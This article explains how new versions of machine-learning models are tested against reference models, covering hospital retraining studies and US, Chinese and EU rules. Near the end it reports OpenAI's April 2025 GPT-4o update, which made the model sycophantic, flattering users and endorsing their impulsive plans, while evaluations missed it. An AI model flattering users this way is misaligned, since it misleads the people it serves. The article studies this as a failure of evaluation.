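Feng's version of the limit also assumes that shifts are bounded, meaning that no model's risk rises by more than a fixed amount, V, between the recent past and the next time point. In this example, the assumption allows a learning rate almost three times as high for the same limit of 0.30, even with V set at twice the penalty for abstaining. The policy can therefore move much faster towards a strategy that approves good updates.

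The guarantee is still loose. In the simulations, ε was 60% of δ, and δ equalled the first model's risk, so the guarantee allowed an average risk 60% higher than the first model's. Because it covers the average over the whole period, risk could be even higher in a single month. The guarantee also applies to only one measure of performance, so a policy could meet it while sensitivity fell, if other improvements offset the loss. If a pandemic or a new treatment caused a shift larger than V, the guarantee would no longer apply.

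Feng notes that without abstention, none of the policies in the study, including keeping the first model, is necessarily safe when the population changes. The abstract of the 2021 conference version, *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes the most pessimistic strategy as one that rescinds approval, which is necessary when no version performs well.

### How fast unchanged models decay

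Recent hospital studies give a clearer picture of the drawbacks of keeping the first model. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used records of 409,307 visits to a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia. Their model estimates each child's probability of admission, and the sum of these probabilities forecasts the beds needed that day. They ran the model through five years of past data, comparing an unchanged version with nine retraining schedules.

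The unchanged model's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell modestly from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but its average bed forecast error rose from 2.7 beds a day to 10.6. The hospital typically admitted fewer than 40 emergency patients a day. With weekly retraining, the forecast error fell from 2.5 beds to 1.8.

| Retraining schedule | Average daily bed error over five years |
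|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The study calls monthly retraining non-inferior to weekly retraining, but the evidence it reports is that the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). This is closer to the no-detected-harm rule than to a non-inferiority test. The gap of 0.16 beds may be too small to matter to the hospital.

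The unchanged model mainly lost calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates. From 2022, when Western Australia had its largest COVID-19 wave until then, the model increasingly predicted too few admissions. A policy based only on the area under the ROC curve would have missed most of this decline.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern at a Perth hospital that treats both adults and children. The model was trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested on the next six years. Left unchanged, it still ranked patients well, with an average area under the curve of 0.875, but its forecasts were off by 7.4 beds a day. Retraining reduced the error to 4.0 beds when done every six months and to 4.5 when done every three months, a difference that was not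 significant. (The abstract swaps these two figures.)

Retraining did not fully stop the decline: the bed error of the retrained models also rose over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent patients made up only a small part of the training set. Both studies deployed every retrained model on schedule without testing it first. Their results favour blind approval over fixed approval for this kind of model, but they don't show whether a testing policy would have done better than either.

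Other models decay more slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a 2026 study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, trained a separate model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. For predicting deaths, the 2008 model had an area under the curve of 0.852, only 0.026 below the 2017 model's 0.878. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, slightly ahead of the most recent one.

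### How to retrain, and when

The choice of training data affects whether an update helps. Feng and colleagues note that a model retrained only on recent data can lose what it learned earlier, while one retrained on all past data may adapt too slowly. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that found retraining on all past data more robust when a model's own predictions influence later data. In that study, repeated updates could raise the false-positive rate while the area under the curve looked stable. A policy that tracks specificity separately might detect this increase.

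When a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are off, a developer may not need to retrain it fully and can instead recalibrate it by converting its old scores into new probabilities. Feng and colleagues note that simple updates like this are often highly effective in medicine, where new data arrive slowly. They are also less likely than full retraining to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

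Even frequent retraining doesn't always prevent a model's performance from declining. In a fraud detection study, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of fraud a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but their performance also declined.

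Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, explain why the timing is hard to choose. A developer usually has only a few examples of how performance changes, doesn't know what the next shift will look like, and has to weigh the cost of retraining against the harm from poor predictions. Detecting a shift isn't enough to justify retraining, because the shift may do less damage than retraining would cost. Their method forecasts the model's future performance, estimates the forecast's uncertainty, and uses both to decide whether to retrain.

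Another approach is to build a model that needs fewer updates. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) argues that computing costs and privacy rules often make frequent retraining impractical. Its method trains a model to perform as well as possible in the worst of a set of plausible future populations. In a test on suicide-risk prediction, performance was more stable from year to year across hospital records from 2005 to 2021, a period that included a change in diagnostic codes and the pandemic. Such a model would lose less performance under a policy of keeping the first model, although preparing for the worst case can reduce accuracy on current patients.

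## Which reference model regulators and developers use

Regulators leave most of the statistics to manufacturers, but some of their rules specify which version an update must be compared with. That version differs between countries and, in the United States, between two FDA procedures.

### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA's predetermined change control plan developed from an idea in its 2019 discussion paper. Once a plan is authorised, the developer can make the updates it describes without a new application. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

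The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance they should reach. The modification protocol covers the data, retraining, tests and acceptance criteria. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts.

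The FDA asks manufacturers to test each newly modified device against both the original, unmodified device and the last modified version. This combines testing against the initial model with testing against the last approved model.

Each test prevents a problem that the other can miss. Testing against the original model stops small losses from adding up until performance drops below the starting level, and testing against the last approved version stops a single update from undoing most of the later gains.

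Neither comparison includes the versions in between, however, so a product can still gradually lose what it has gained since the original, as in this example with a margin of five points:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the original | Against the previous version | Against version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.70 | 0.70 | | | |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Acceptable | Acceptable | |
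| 3 | 0.81 | 0.86 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.83 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Version 6 passes both of the FDA's comparisons even though it is six points worse than version 2 on both endpoints. The decline could continue until the product performed only about as well as the original. A policy that tested against every earlier approved model would have stopped the decline at version 4.

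An appendix to the guidance comes closer to that stricter policy. It includes a sample question about how the manufacturer will evaluate "equivalent or improved performance" relative to previously validated versions, including the original. Read literally, the question covers every earlier validated version. But the FDA offers these questions as prompts and notes that some will not apply to a given device.

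The impact assessment uses only the original device as its reference. The manufacturer compares the original to a version with each planned change, one at a time, and then describes the cumulative impact of all the changes. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making the updates, so the assessment can only predict their combined effect and can't detect a decline that builds up later.

### Acceptance criteria in the FDA's examples

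The guidance illustrates change control plans with six hypothetical devices, and their acceptance criteria use several kinds of reference:

| Device | Planned change | Acceptance criterion | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retrain to reduce false alarms | Significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin | Original device |
| Skin lesion software | Run on more phones and tablets | Minimum performance | Level set in the plan |
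| Ventilator settings software | Retrain for one group of patients | Variability within a stated range | Level set in the plan |
| Shoulder ultrasound software | Retrain to improve accuracy | Significantly superior sensitivity and specificity | Not stated |
| Feeding tube software | Retrain, and support more X-ray machines | Sensitivity raised from the original level to a target | Level set in the plan |
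| Cancer imaging system | Detect lesions faster | Sensitivity and specificity no lower than a stated level | Level set in the plan |

None of the six criteria mentions the last modified version, although the main text of the guidance recommends testing against it. The FDA describes the examples as brief summaries, so a real plan would contain more. But a manufacturer that copied the examples closely could write a plan that protects only the original level of performance.

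The intensive care monitor, whose criterion is close to the standard that Feng and colleagues use, illustrates the difference between testing against the original model and testing against the last approved one. Suppose the original device has a false alarm rate of 20% and the first update cuts it to 10%. A second update with a rate of 15% and unchanged sensitivity could still pass against the original, because 15% is better than 20%. Hospitals would then get 50% more false alarms than they had with the first update.

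The FDA does not prescribe a margin, significance level or statistical test, so the manufacturer proposes them and the agency reviews them with the rest of the plan. If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test makes sense after a data-handling error, for example, but every repeat gives an unacceptable update another chance to pass by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data, but does not specify a correction.

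The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it. A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and the agency can seize the product or seek an injunction if the manufacturer makes the change without a required application. The choice of reference model therefore matters most when the manufacturer writes the plan.

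Later oversight may not reveal a poor choice of reference model. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so the FDA's database of such events does not capture it. There is also little experience with updates so far. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

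### Chains of cleared devices

Under the 510(k) procedure, the FDA clears a device by comparing it with an earlier one, called the predicate. The cleared device can then serve as the predicate for another. Small losses can therefore add up along a chain of clearances, as they can in a series of non-inferiority drug trials.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 (*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, 2023). More than a third of the devices came from predicates that did not use AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain. These findings raise doubts about how much a comparison with a predicate can show, since programs that perform different tasks have no common measure of accuracy. But the study did not measure whether later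 devices performed worse than earlier ones, so it is not evidence of bio-creep.

Change control plans could have made such chains riskier, because a predicate's performance might decline through updates that the FDA never reviewed one by one. The 2022 law prevents this by requiring the manufacturer of a new device to compare it with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan. If the FDA cleared a predicate with a sensitivity of 0.85, and updates under its plan have since lowered this to 0.81, the comparison still uses 0.85.

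If the updates had instead raised sensitivity to 0.90, the comparison would still use 0.85, so the improvement would not raise the standard for the next device. Releasing an update does not change the reference, because an updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

A manufacturer may also need a new clearance for its own device, for example to make a change that the plan does not cover. In that case the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made under the plan and a description of the device's current performance. It does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate.

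### China's comparison with the last registration

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not allow a medical device to keep learning while it is in use. The manufacturer has to lock the model and treat each new version as a software update. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, explain how the regulator's guideline sorts these updates:

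- An algorithm-driven update changes the algorithm itself. It normally counts as major, and the manufacturer has to submit it for review.
- A data-driven update adds new training data. It counts as major if performance differs significantly from the last registration.
- Any other data-driven update is minor. The manufacturer can handle it through its own quality management system, without a new submission.

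The last registered version stays the reference through any number of minor updates. Between registrations, the rule for data-driven updates resembles initial-model testing, so a series of small losses can't gradually lower the reference. A new registration replaces the reference, as an approval does in last-approved testing. Because the rule applies to differences in both directions, a large improvement also needs a new registration. The improved version then becomes the reference for later updates, whereas under initial-model testing the reference would have stayed at the old level.

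The test is the weakness because, like the no-detected-harm rule, it treats an update as minor unless the data show a significant difference. With a standard error of three points, for example, a five-point loss of sensitivity would go unreviewed about 62% of the time in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to test on fewer cases.

Independent test data could reduce this problem. The regulator has proposed that a qualified laboratory test devices on certified "assessment datasets" that manufacturers could not see. According to Liu and Yu, using one is optional but strengthens an application. They do not specify which version the regulator uses as the reference when it reviews a major update.

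### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when an update is a "substantial modification" of the system that passed the original assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity* that a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act has no rule that an update must match a particular earlier model.

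Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a planned change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in the technical documentation for the original assessment. The reference is therefore this documentation rather than a model's score. This is closest to initial-model testing because releasing a new version does not change the reference, but the Act does not include a statistical test.

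González and colleagues see the Act and the FDA's plans as taking much the same approach, in which the manufacturer describes its updates in advance and can then release them without another approval. *AEGIS* is more cautious, noting that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains unclear and that no EU instrument is yet equivalent to the American plan. Both can be right, because the Act permits planned changes without setting out how a manufacturer should get a plan accepted.

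The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under its original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

González and colleagues point out that neither the American nor the European rules define better or worse performance. They want manufacturers to settle several questions before approval, including how much weight each measure gets, what happens if an update helps some patients and harms others, and how large a change must be to count as substantial. Without those decisions, two manufacturers could use the same reference model and data and still reach opposite conclusions about an update.

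Even an update that stays within the original assessment can cause trouble for users. A doctor who has learned when to trust the old version may misjudge a new one that gives different answers for the same patients. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that reporting every change would overwhelm users, so they propose telling each group only about changes that pass a threshold relevant to its work. These changes are most naturally measured against the version the users know, even if the legal reference is much older.

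### General-purpose AI

Rules are less settled for models that can write, converse and perform many tasks. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices built on generative AI, both before and after they reach the market. Outside medicine, developers mostly choose for themselves what to compare their models against.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, shows how an update can pass its comparisons and still be worse. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began returning users to an earlier version three days later.

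OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it made before deploying a new version of its model. The offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable scores and user reactions. The checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

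An A/B test normally compares a new version with the one in use, so this part of the process resembled last-approved testing. OpenAI's account does not name a reference model for the offline evaluations. A different reference would probably not have helped, because no comparison can detect a loss on an unmeasured endpoint. The fault may even have improved the A/B test results, since people can enjoy flattery.

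OpenAI also said that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. In its guidance on medical devices, the FDA addresses this risk by asking manufacturers to test planned modifications individually and in combination.

Some developers need a standard for models that they or their customers will retrain many times. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) propose a fixed performance threshold instead of a reference model. They examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models, which are general models given further training for a particular task. Most documents in their random sample reported evaluation scores, but only for a single released version, and none of the 300 models had a reported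 figure for how often the same training process fails.

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained a model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed. Most versions scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the minimum score, and several performed close to chance. A developer who retrained this model for every update without testing it would sometimes deploy a version that barely worked. Testing each version against a fixed minimum score would catch such failures, but a version that just passed could still replace a much better one.

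The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly used the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment as its reference model. Anthropic had to carry out a new comprehensive assessment if a new model was "notably more capable" than that reference. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The policy concerned dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, so the worry was that a new model might be too capable, not that it might be less accurate.

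Comparing each new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment prevents a series of small increases from going unassessed. Suppose each model has 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. If each were compared only with its immediate predecessor, none would reach the fourfold threshold. But the first three models would have 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9 times the effective compute of the last comprehensively assessed model, so the third would need a comprehensive assessment. The comparison decided only whether that assessment was necessary. In the assessment itself, Anthropic judged the model against fixed capability thresholds, not against an earlier model.
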